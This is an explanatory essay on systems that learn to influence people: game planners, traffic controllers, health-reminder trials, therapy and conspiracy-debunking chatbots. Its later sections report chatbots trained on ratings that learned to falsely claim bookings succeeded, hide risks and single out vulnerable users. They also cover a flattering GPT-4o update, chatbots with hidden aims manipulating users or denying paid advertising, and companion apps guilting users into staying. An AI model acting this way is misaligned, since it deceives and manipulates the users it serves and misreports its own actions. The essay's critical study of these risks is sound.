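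If the planner divides the full 200 units equally, each player receives 50. If each player then returns about 36 and keeps 14, the pool refills, and they can repeat this indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 gains 36 extra units immediately but shrinks the next pool to 150. Everyone then receives about 12 fewer units, so the other three players bear three quarters of the loss.

Equal sharing usually failed, and only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving something. Sharing in proportion to what each player had last returned did better in total, but a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. At least one player lasted to the end in 60% of those games, but all four never did.

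The researchers trained a planner on simulated players to maximise the total that players kept. With new human groups, that total was about 150% higher than under proportional sharing, the best of the simple rules. The split was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. In 65% of the planner's games, at least one player was still taking part at round 40, and in more than half of those, all four were.

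Its method was to shut out players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then make them a generous offer. It was also more generous to everyone when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula for the share that player i receives:

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc, with w = (R/200)²²

R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round, and Σc is what all four players returned. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. w falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so players who returned more receive much more. The formula did about as well as the learned planner and left less inequality. After more training, a second version of the planner produced a higher total than the formula, but again with more inequality.

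In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Players kept more in each successive game with the learned planner, but less under proportional sharing. This is encouraging, because other kinds of steering can wear off quickly. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) changed only the default amount that people took from a shared resource. A default meant to protect the resource briefly reduced what people took, but its effect faded faster than that of a greedy default. Koster's planner changed what people received, so they had a continuing reason to respond to it. However, the planner was in use throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have kept sharing without it.

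*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the idea to larger networks in which several local pools overlap. It offers designs to test but no new evidence about people, because its players are all simulated and follow a fixed rule that was not learned from human behaviour.

### Fewer traffic jams

Traffic jams often have no obvious cause. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back stop. In a demonstration on a circular track, 22 cars set off evenly spaced at the same speed, and waves of braking soon appeared. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports an experiment in which one of the cars was automated and could hold a steadier speed. In one run, fuel use rose by 63.8% when a strong wave formed. After the researchers switched on the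 automated car's controller, the standard deviation of speeds fell by 54.7%.

Traffic is harder to smooth on a motorway, because it has several lanes and no closed loop. In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, which *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls the largest experiment of its kind. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) follows one of the cars through a wave. Speed variance was 52% lower among cars up to 400 metres behind it than among the cars ahead.

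The waves came back about 600 metres behind the car. Over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance in speed was 5% higher than ahead. This was a single run, and the researchers did not measure journey times. The car's controller used equations they had worked out rather than learning. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of camera data from the same road to estimate how much smoothing could cut emissions, but it does not include a new road test.

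A learned system has set speed limits on that road since March 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 electronic signs along 17 miles, which nearly 160,000 commuters pass each day. Every 30 seconds, the program chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour for each sign, based on nearby traffic and the limit at the next sign down the road.

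The researchers trained the program in a traffic simulator with a three-part reward. It lost points for showing a high limit in congestion, and gained them for slowing traffic gradually and for raising the limit when the road was clear. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey, but an obedient driver also slows the cars behind. Fixed safety rules override the program about 2% of the time, and limits can't drop by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next.

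In preliminary data, crashes fell by 26% and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, by 50%. If these figures are right, this is by far the most valuable result in this line of research. But they come from comparing one year with another, and other things on the road may also have changed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned system warned drivers of slow traffic 14% more accurately than the program it replaced, and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. Those comparisons show that the signs worked better, but they don't measure how much the switch to a learned system changed drivers' behaviour.

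A driver who obeys the sign may arrive slightly later, and the benefit goes to other drivers further back, who will never know they were spared a crash.

### What the participants knew

In the main colouring experiment, nobody told players that some of their neighbours were bots. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021) used the same approach. Hiding the bots makes it easier to measure their effect, but it also prevents people from objecting to them.

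Shirado and Christakis later repeated their most successful condition with 340 people who knew which neighbours were bots. According to the supplement, these groups took 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when the bots were hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real slowdown. One player concentrated on the humans because the bots seemed to know what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to help the bots. In some other games, people cooperate less once they know a partner is a bot.

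McKee and colleagues gave people more say, since all participants consented to the study and could refuse any link the planner recommended. Refusing a single link is easy, but judging a strategy that involves 16 people and 15 rounds is much harder. The researchers suggest letting people opt out of such a system entirely and giving affected communities a part in directing it.

In Koster's experiments, players knew that a "manager" controlled the pool. They clearly preferred the formula to the learned planner, which they found less fair and harder to understand, even though it made people richer. This may be partly because the instructions explained how the formula worked but gave only the learned planner's goal, which was for everybody to make as much money as possible. Players may have disliked the planner's decisions, or just the lack of an explanation.

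Drivers on the circular track knew they were in an experiment but not what it was for. The commuters behind the automated car on Interstate 24 were ordinary traffic and had no practical way to decline. The speed signs on the same road are at least visible to the drivers they are meant to influence, even if few know that a program learned how to set them.

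## What can individuals gain?

A timely reminder to take diabetes pills helps the patient who receives it, whereas a driver who slows down for a speed limit set by a learning system mostly helps the people behind. The patient has probably agreed to the reminders. Influence like these reminders is the easiest kind to defend because it serves a goal the person already has. Researchers have also tested it in randomised trials, some lasting months.

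### Choosing tomorrow's reminder

Text messages can help people take their medicines, but many programs send everyone the same texts. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of software that learned which texts worked for whom. The trial, REINFORCE, involved 60 people with type 2 diabetes at a large hospital in Massachusetts.

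The researchers wrote 128 messages. Some showed how many days in the past week the patient had taken her pills, some mentioned loved ones, and some included a question to make her think. A message could stress the benefits of taking the pills, the dangers of missing them, or neither. An electronic cap on each bottle recorded when she took a pill. The program's daily reward was the share of that day's doses she had taken, from 0 to 1.

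Suppose the program has only two messages. Message A tells the patient how she did last week, and message B mentions her family. For each one, the program keeps an estimate of the share of pills she will take after receiving it, say 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. It sends A, and she takes one of her two pills, which is a reward of 0.5. The program then moves its estimate for A a little towards that result:

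new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

If α, the learning rate, is 0.1, the estimate for A falls from 0.70 to 0.68. The program still picks A, which is sensible after a single bad day. If she takes half her pills after A on seven days in total, the estimate drops just below 0.60 and the program switches to B. It should also send B now and then before that happens, because it can't correct an estimate for B that is too low without sending B.

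The real program estimated the effect of each feature of a message separately. It also used facts about each patient, such as age and number of medicines, so it could apply what it learned from one patient to another. It was a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that judges each action by the result that soon follows. Such a program is poorly suited to long schemes like the profit-seeking trustee's.

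Lauffenburger and colleagues randomly assigned 29 patients to receive daily messages and 31 to receive none. Over six months, patients who got messages took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% for those who didn't. The difference grew from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and number of medicines. The adjusted result warrants caution because the trial was small, the adjustment doubled the difference, and the confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 27.1 points. Dropout was a minor problem, since only four patients failed to complete the follow-up and the analysis included all 60.

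A bigger weakness is that the control group got no reminders. Sending everyone the same text every morning might have worked just as well, and Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. They offer some evidence that the program was learning. Over the trial, the features of its messages accounted for more and more of the variation in pill-taking, eventually over 40%. But the same pattern would appear if the program increasingly sent one kind of message to people who always take their pills, even if the messages changed nobody's behaviour.

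The reward also counted only the pills patients took, not how they felt, so a message that frightened a patient into taking them would score as well as one that encouraged her. In practice, the program used many warnings at first and more encouragement later.

### Walking further

Unlike REINFORCE, the DIAMANTE trial compared messages chosen by a learning program with messages drawn at random from the same collection. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) used an app to count the steps of people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group received daily messages chosen by the program, a second received the random messages, and a third received only a weekly question about their mood.

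The researchers estimated that daily steps rose by 19% with the learned messages, 1.6% with the random ones and 3.9% with the weekly question. That looks like strong evidence for learning, since random messages achieved almost nothing. But the groups did not start from the same level:

| Messages | Estimated daily steps at the start | Estimated daily steps after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the program | 3,197 | 3,803 |
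| Chosen at random | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 |

The group that got learned messages started lowest and ended only 46 steps a day ahead of the group that got random ones. The differences at the start were not statistically significant, so they may well have been chance. If so, some of the improvement may have been chance too, because people who happen to be walking unusually little often walk more later, whatever messages they get.

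The program also sent more messages than random selection did. It left out the daily feedback 6% of the time and the motivational message 9% of the time, compared with about 20% and 24% under random selection. Sending more was part of what the program had learned, but a simple rule to send a message every day might have provided much of the benefit.

Aguilera and colleagues planned for 276 participants but recruited 195 and analysed 168, leaving out people who never properly installed the app or whose step data were unusable. The advantage was clearest among the 63 patients recruited through public clinics, where steps rose by about 31% with the learned messages. Among the 105 people recruited online, the three groups did not differ significantly in how fast their steps increased.

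Step counts are an imperfect measure of exercise, because a phone counts steps only while someone is carrying it. A person who gets a daily message about her step count might start carrying her phone to the kitchen, which would raise the program's reward without her exercising more.

*Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier trial that sent messages to 27 sedentary patients. Those whose messages came from a learning program became more active than those who got generic weekly ones. Together, these trials make it plausible that learning programs help people walk more, but they are too small to show by how much.

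### A large trial that found no benefit from learning

Some of the same researchers then tried the method on mental health, with many more people. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) report on 1,121 adults who used a texting program called StayWell for 60 days. One group got daily tips chosen by a learning program, such as breaking a task into smaller steps or breathing slowly when anxious. A second group got random tips, and a third got none. All three groups received a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9, and this rating served as the learning program's reward.

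Across the whole trial, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%, with no significant difference between the groups. People who only rated their mood improved about as much as those who received personalised tips, and they answered the daily question more often.

Without the other two groups, the 25% fall would have looked like a success for the learning program. People often join a mental health study when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better two months later anyway. Rating their mood every day may also help. The trial can't separate these explanations, because every participant did the daily ratings.

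The learning program may have had too little data to learn from. It fitted a separate model for each person and chose from seven options (six kinds of tip, or none) at three times of day, so it had 21 combinations to compare in about 60 days. Nobody in its group got any one option more than 18 times, which was also the maximum in the random group. The program therefore seems to have chosen almost at random.

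The system was also learning to raise mood ratings, which is slightly different from reducing depression, the outcome the researchers measured. A tip that cheers somebody up for an afternoon will raise the mood rating but may do little for depression.

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues did find signs that people with mild or minimal depression benefited from the learned messages. But they looked for this after the trial, so a new trial would have to confirm it. They also left out 54 people who quit by texting "stop" and 97 who did not get the learned messages as intended because of a coding error.

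### Therapy from a chatbot

Unlike a program that picks from prewritten tips, a chatbot can respond to what a person tells it. Researchers have tested several chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (2017) describes the first such randomised trial of a text chatbot, Woebot. After two weeks, depression had fallen more among college students who used it than among those who received only information. The effect was moderate, at about 0.44 standard deviations, and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, reports consistent short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety.

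Therabot, a newer chatbot, generates its own replies. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, more than 70 specialists spent 100,000 hours refining it. It therefore learned mainly from what experts consider good therapy, whereas the texting programs learned from how each person responded. *The Digital Mirror* describes a 2025 trial in which Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot with 210 people who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used it for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Eating disorder symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, and the difference remained at the eight-week follow-up.

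A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know that they aren't getting the treatment yet, and they may put off doing anything else about their problems. People with the chatbot expect to get better and have something to do each day. StayWell's participants improved substantially even when all they did was rate their mood, which suggests that these differences could matter. Much of Therabot's effect may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of its therapy, though someone who would otherwise wait months for a therapist may not mind why she feels better.

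*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The comparison with ChatGPT can show whether the therapeutic design helps more than simply having a chatbot to talk to. But with roughly 60 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

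### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A depressed person usually wants to feel better, but a person who thinks the moon landings were a hoax hasn't asked anybody to change his mind. On reflection, he might still accept the influence if he wants his beliefs to be true and gets real evidence he can check.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

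Some people, for example, argue that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel, so the hijacked planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center. In an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Costello and colleagues describe how the chatbot answers this with figures that few relatives would have at hand at a family dinner. It agrees that the fuel doesn't melt steel, then explains that it burns hot enough to more than halve the steel's strength, which is enough for a collapse.

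The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief by about 20%, for instance from 80 to 64. About a quarter of participants no longer believed the theory afterwards. Most of the others still believed it. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that the longings that drew people to such beliefs remain. He may be right, but the result counts against the view that evidence has no effect on these people's beliefs.

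The chatbot also seems to have persuaded people with accurate claims. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. These figures apply to that model with those instructions, and a different prompt could direct the same persuasive ability towards spreading false beliefs.

The study was later found to contain embarrassing errors, but they don't seem to have produced the effect. As Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put extra rows into the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. Of the 2,094 people who passed the screening, 2,044 had rated their belief both before and after, and the reduction was again about 20%. The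 political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

### Which part of the conversation does the work?

*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people that tested whether these conversations work because people trust a computer more than a person on a touchy subject. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked whether participants thought they were dealing with a human or an AI, which suggests that the content of the conversation mattered more than who seemed to be providing it. *Just the facts* reports a broader test, with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted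 through most of the changes, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular wording.

Facts alone seem to do much less. The same team studied conspiracy theories about two recent events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. As New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants either talked to the chatbot about their theory, read a sheet of 15 facts with citations, or talked to an AI about cats and dogs. Belief fell by about seven points out of 100 in the group that discussed their theory, compared with the group that talked about cats and dogs. The chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet, which implies that the sheet lowered belief by little more than one point.

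A chatbot can respond to the particular reason a person gives, which a list of 15 facts may not address. But the chatbot also held people's attention for nearly seven minutes and asked them questions, so its advantage may not come only from tailoring its answers. When little was known about an event, it relied less on facts and more on warning against hasty conclusions. This might explain why the effect seems smaller for such events than for old theories, about which there is far more evidence to cite.

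### Do the benefits last?

Costello and colleagues have the best evidence of a lasting benefit, even though their intervention was by far the shortest. In the first of their two experiments, they asked people about their belief again after ten days and two months. The effect had not faded, presumably because someone who has learned why a steel tower can collapse doesn't need the chatbot to explain it again.

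Weaker evidence suggests that people also learn to be more careful in general. A second attempt to assassinate Trump came two months after the first. Participants who had talked to the chatbot about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would be hidden from the public. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death was less conclusive.

Nobody knows whether the reminders' effects last after the messages stop. REINFORCE and DIAMANTE measured pill-taking and steps only while the messages were arriving. Six months of reminders might have built a habit that continues without them, or patients might have come to rely on the texts and would forget their pills more often once the texts stopped. Researchers could find out by switching off the messages for a random half of the patients and continuing to track everyone's pill-taking with the electronic bottle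 caps.

A system can be useful even if its benefit ends when people stop using it, as with glasses. But unlike glasses, a system that learns can change after someone starts relying on it. A patient who needs a reminder program for the rest of her life also needs its owner to keep rewarding it when she takes her pills, rather than for something more profitable.

It is hard to tell from how much people use a therapy chatbot whether they have come to depend on it. Most participants in the Woebot trial used the chatbot nearly every day, which the researchers counted as high engagement. That is a good sign in a two-week trial, but after two years it could mean that people had become dependent on the chatbot, since a person who has recovered should need less therapy.

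## How can learned influence be turned against users?

A company can easily record how often people use its chatbot, but it is much harder to find out whether the chatbot helps them. Companies therefore tend to train and judge their systems on approval, clicks or sales. A system can raise these numbers by giving people what they need, but it may be easier to hide bad news or make it awkward to leave.

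### What chatbots learn from approval

Williams and Carroll tested this with chatbots that learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all their test situations. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each batch of conversations.

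In one situation, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

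Other simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which made these users more likely to try it. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore earned its reward by changing what users did. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

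The chatbots also learned to encourage people who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with any political opinion, however extreme. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar ones appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The chatbots could learn to single out a vulnerable 2% of users partly because doing so can earn more good ratings than treating everyone alike. Suppose 100 people tell a therapy chatbot that they are tempted to start drinking again. Ninety-eight of them give a thumbs-up for good advice, and the other two give one only for encouragement to drink. A chatbot that gives everybody good advice gets 98 good ratings, and one that encourages everybody to drink gets two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly gets all 100.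 The gain is small, but the ratings include no penalty for the harmful advice.

In the main version of this experiment, the vulnerable users came with a description hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even without this hint. A chatbot usually has a good deal of information about the user who is about to rate it and almost none about a paid rater, so training on users' own ratings makes this kind of targeting easier.

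When the researchers also let some of the models write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always described the harmful answer as good for the user. This text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but someone who relied on it to check the model would find mostly kind intentions.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would approve of. The results are good evidence of what this kind of training does when some people reward bad advice, but they don't show how many real people do this.

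### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update is the best-documented case of something similar in a real product, although its causes are harder to determine. On the Sunday after the release, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of the model.

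OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But none of the tests used to decide whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a release mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do, rather than harm to an ordinary user who wants advice. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

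In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That fits Williams and Carroll's experiments well, but users' ratings were only one of several possible causes of the flattery. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

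A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator suggested another explanation, the wording of the system prompt. He claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. The comparison can't settle the matter, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night and some of the differences may have been part of the fix.

It is also unclear how much harm the update did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even if only a tiny proportion acted on bad advice, that would be many people, but the company published no estimate of how many did. Many people simply found the flattery ridiculous. Others liked GPT-4o's manner, and some protested when OpenAI later retired the model.

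### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real people would follow a chatbot that was working against them. The study involved 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. The researchers gave two of the versions a hidden aim through instructions, without training them to manipulate anyone. These versions were offered 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one.

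Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker. One met the buyer's needs and budget. Another was suspiciously cheap, could only be pre-ordered and had hardly any reviews, like many products in online scams. A third had more features than the buyer wanted and cost too much. A fourth was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For these, the best option was to deal with the problem, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

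Everyone rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. One of the manipulative versions also had a list of established psychological tactics to use.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
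| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 62.3% with the chatbot that had a hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral one. Those figures would make the effect somewhat smaller, but still large.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched. If this holds more widely, a company might be able to manipulate its customers without expertise in psychology, just by instructing a chatbot to favour one product. The tactics may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people considering purchases, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful.

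These results probably overstate how easily a chatbot could mislead a careful buyer. The products were imaginary and unbranded, so participants couldn't look up reviews or rely on past experience, and they weren't spending their own money. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health problems that might make the study distressing. Some of those people might be easier to manipulate, and some are likely to ask a chatbot for emotional advice.

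### Advertisements inside the answers

A hidden aim can be subtler than selling people something that doesn't exist. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that gave ordinary help but worked products into its answers. The researchers built a website that looked like ChatGPT and asked 179 people to use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. A program identified the topic of each conversation, built a profile of the user and picked a product to mention. Some people saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and others saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

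About half of the people who had the link did not notice it, and no more than four clicked it. Many participants noticed brand names without realising they were advertisements. One assumed the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn and the course provider Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy.

People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than people who received none did, probably because they mistook the product links for sources. Each group had only about 30 people, and nobody saw both kinds of answer, so this is weak evidence that people prefer answers with advertisements. The older GPT-3.5 did not produce the same effect, and people who saw its unlabelled advertisements were the most negative about the products.

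The advertisements made some answers worse. A teacher who asked for help with a cover letter received one that praised the design website Canva, which the teacher had presumably not planned to mention. Another participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers that a smaller model had written with and without the advertising instructions. The answers with advertising scored lower in every category.

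Like Sabour's chatbots, this one followed instructions and did not learn from its sales. Meta's ad-writing model shows how a company might add such learning. The company could record which product mentions led to a purchase and train the chatbot to produce more like them. The researchers put an advertisement into every answer where the product was even remotely relevant, nearly eight per conversation on average. A commercial chatbot could use far fewer, which would make them less annoying and harder to spot.

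### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn more when people stay longer, and many users tell the chatbot when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot. A goodbye gives the app a chance to try to keep the user in the conversation.

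The researchers said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps to see how they would respond. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user in 37.4% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did.

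The researchers then tried five such replies on 1,161 people, who had each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, imagined that they were using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
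| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold. That figure sounds more dramatic than it is because most people in the neutral group sent no further messages. The most effective reply kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer.

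People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The most successful reply kept them talking by making them curious, while some of the others made them angry, and they wrote back to complain. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it. One person, whose companion had grabbed their arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening.

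Pleading and arm-grabbing would probably drive customers away, which gives a company some reason to avoid them. But the promise of one more thing to say kept people longest, and it did not make them any more eager to quit the app. A company that tested several replies and kept whichever held people longest would choose this one, and would probably get few complaints to make it reconsider.

The audit does not establish whether companies wrote the replies into the chatbots' instructions or the models learned them from engagement data or from stories in their training text. Their absence from Flourish suggests that companies can avoid them. The experiments lasted only minutes, so they can't show whether such tactics make people dependent over months.

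### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Flattery is harder to object to than a chatbot that pressures users to stay, since it usually makes the user feel better. But in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to take steps to repair it than people whose chatbot was less agreeable. This is worrying because it could also affect the other person in the conflict.

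The researchers looked for a reason in the chatbots' answers and found that the sycophantic ones were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests an explanation, but the explanation makes sense. Someone who has shouted at her sister and hears only that her anger was justified has little reason to call and apologise.

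Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. "Dependence" is a strong word for this, because people also return to things they simply like. The effect on training matters more. A company that chose between the two chatbots by asking users which gave better answers would choose the one that left more quarrels unresolved, and it would not hear from people like the sister.

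### Signs of harm in real conversations

All these experiments measure what people do in situations researchers arranged. The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation might give the user false beliefs, for instance if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The user might let Claude make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. The user might also hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does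 next.

One version of Claude screened out conversations with little relevance, such as technical work. A stronger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each was severe in more than one conversation in 10,000. If there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

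Milder problems were more common. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe risk that users were handing over their actions, which would be about 0.9% of the sample. They analysed 7,883 with the same level of risk for moral judgements and 7,200 for false beliefs, or about 0.5% each. At least one of these risks was moderate or severe in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

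The accuracy of these figures depends on how well Claude judges its own conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with people's, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a case that a person rated moderate and Claude rated severe would count as a match. It provides little assurance about the exact share of severe cases, and the researchers warn against treating their estimates as precise.

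They also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had done something that seemed to go against their own values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said it didn't sound like them.

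Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly. But the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have done the same anyway. A man who already believes that his neighbours are spying on him might confront them whether or not Claude agrees. Claude more often endorsed something the user already suspected, or was too confident about things it could not know, such as what another person was thinking. It rarely invented the false beliefs.

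### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across different subjects, so better ratings for conversations about people's private lives don't fully explain it.

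Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. A system trained on these ratings would therefore learn to avoid harm that users recognise, but it might also learn to cause more harm that goes unnoticed.

This is the evidence from real users that comes closest to Williams and Carroll's simulations, but it has some gaps. People who rate a chatbot may differ from those who don't, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so it might reflect something other than the risky part. The users also didn't see a more careful answer, which some might have preferred.

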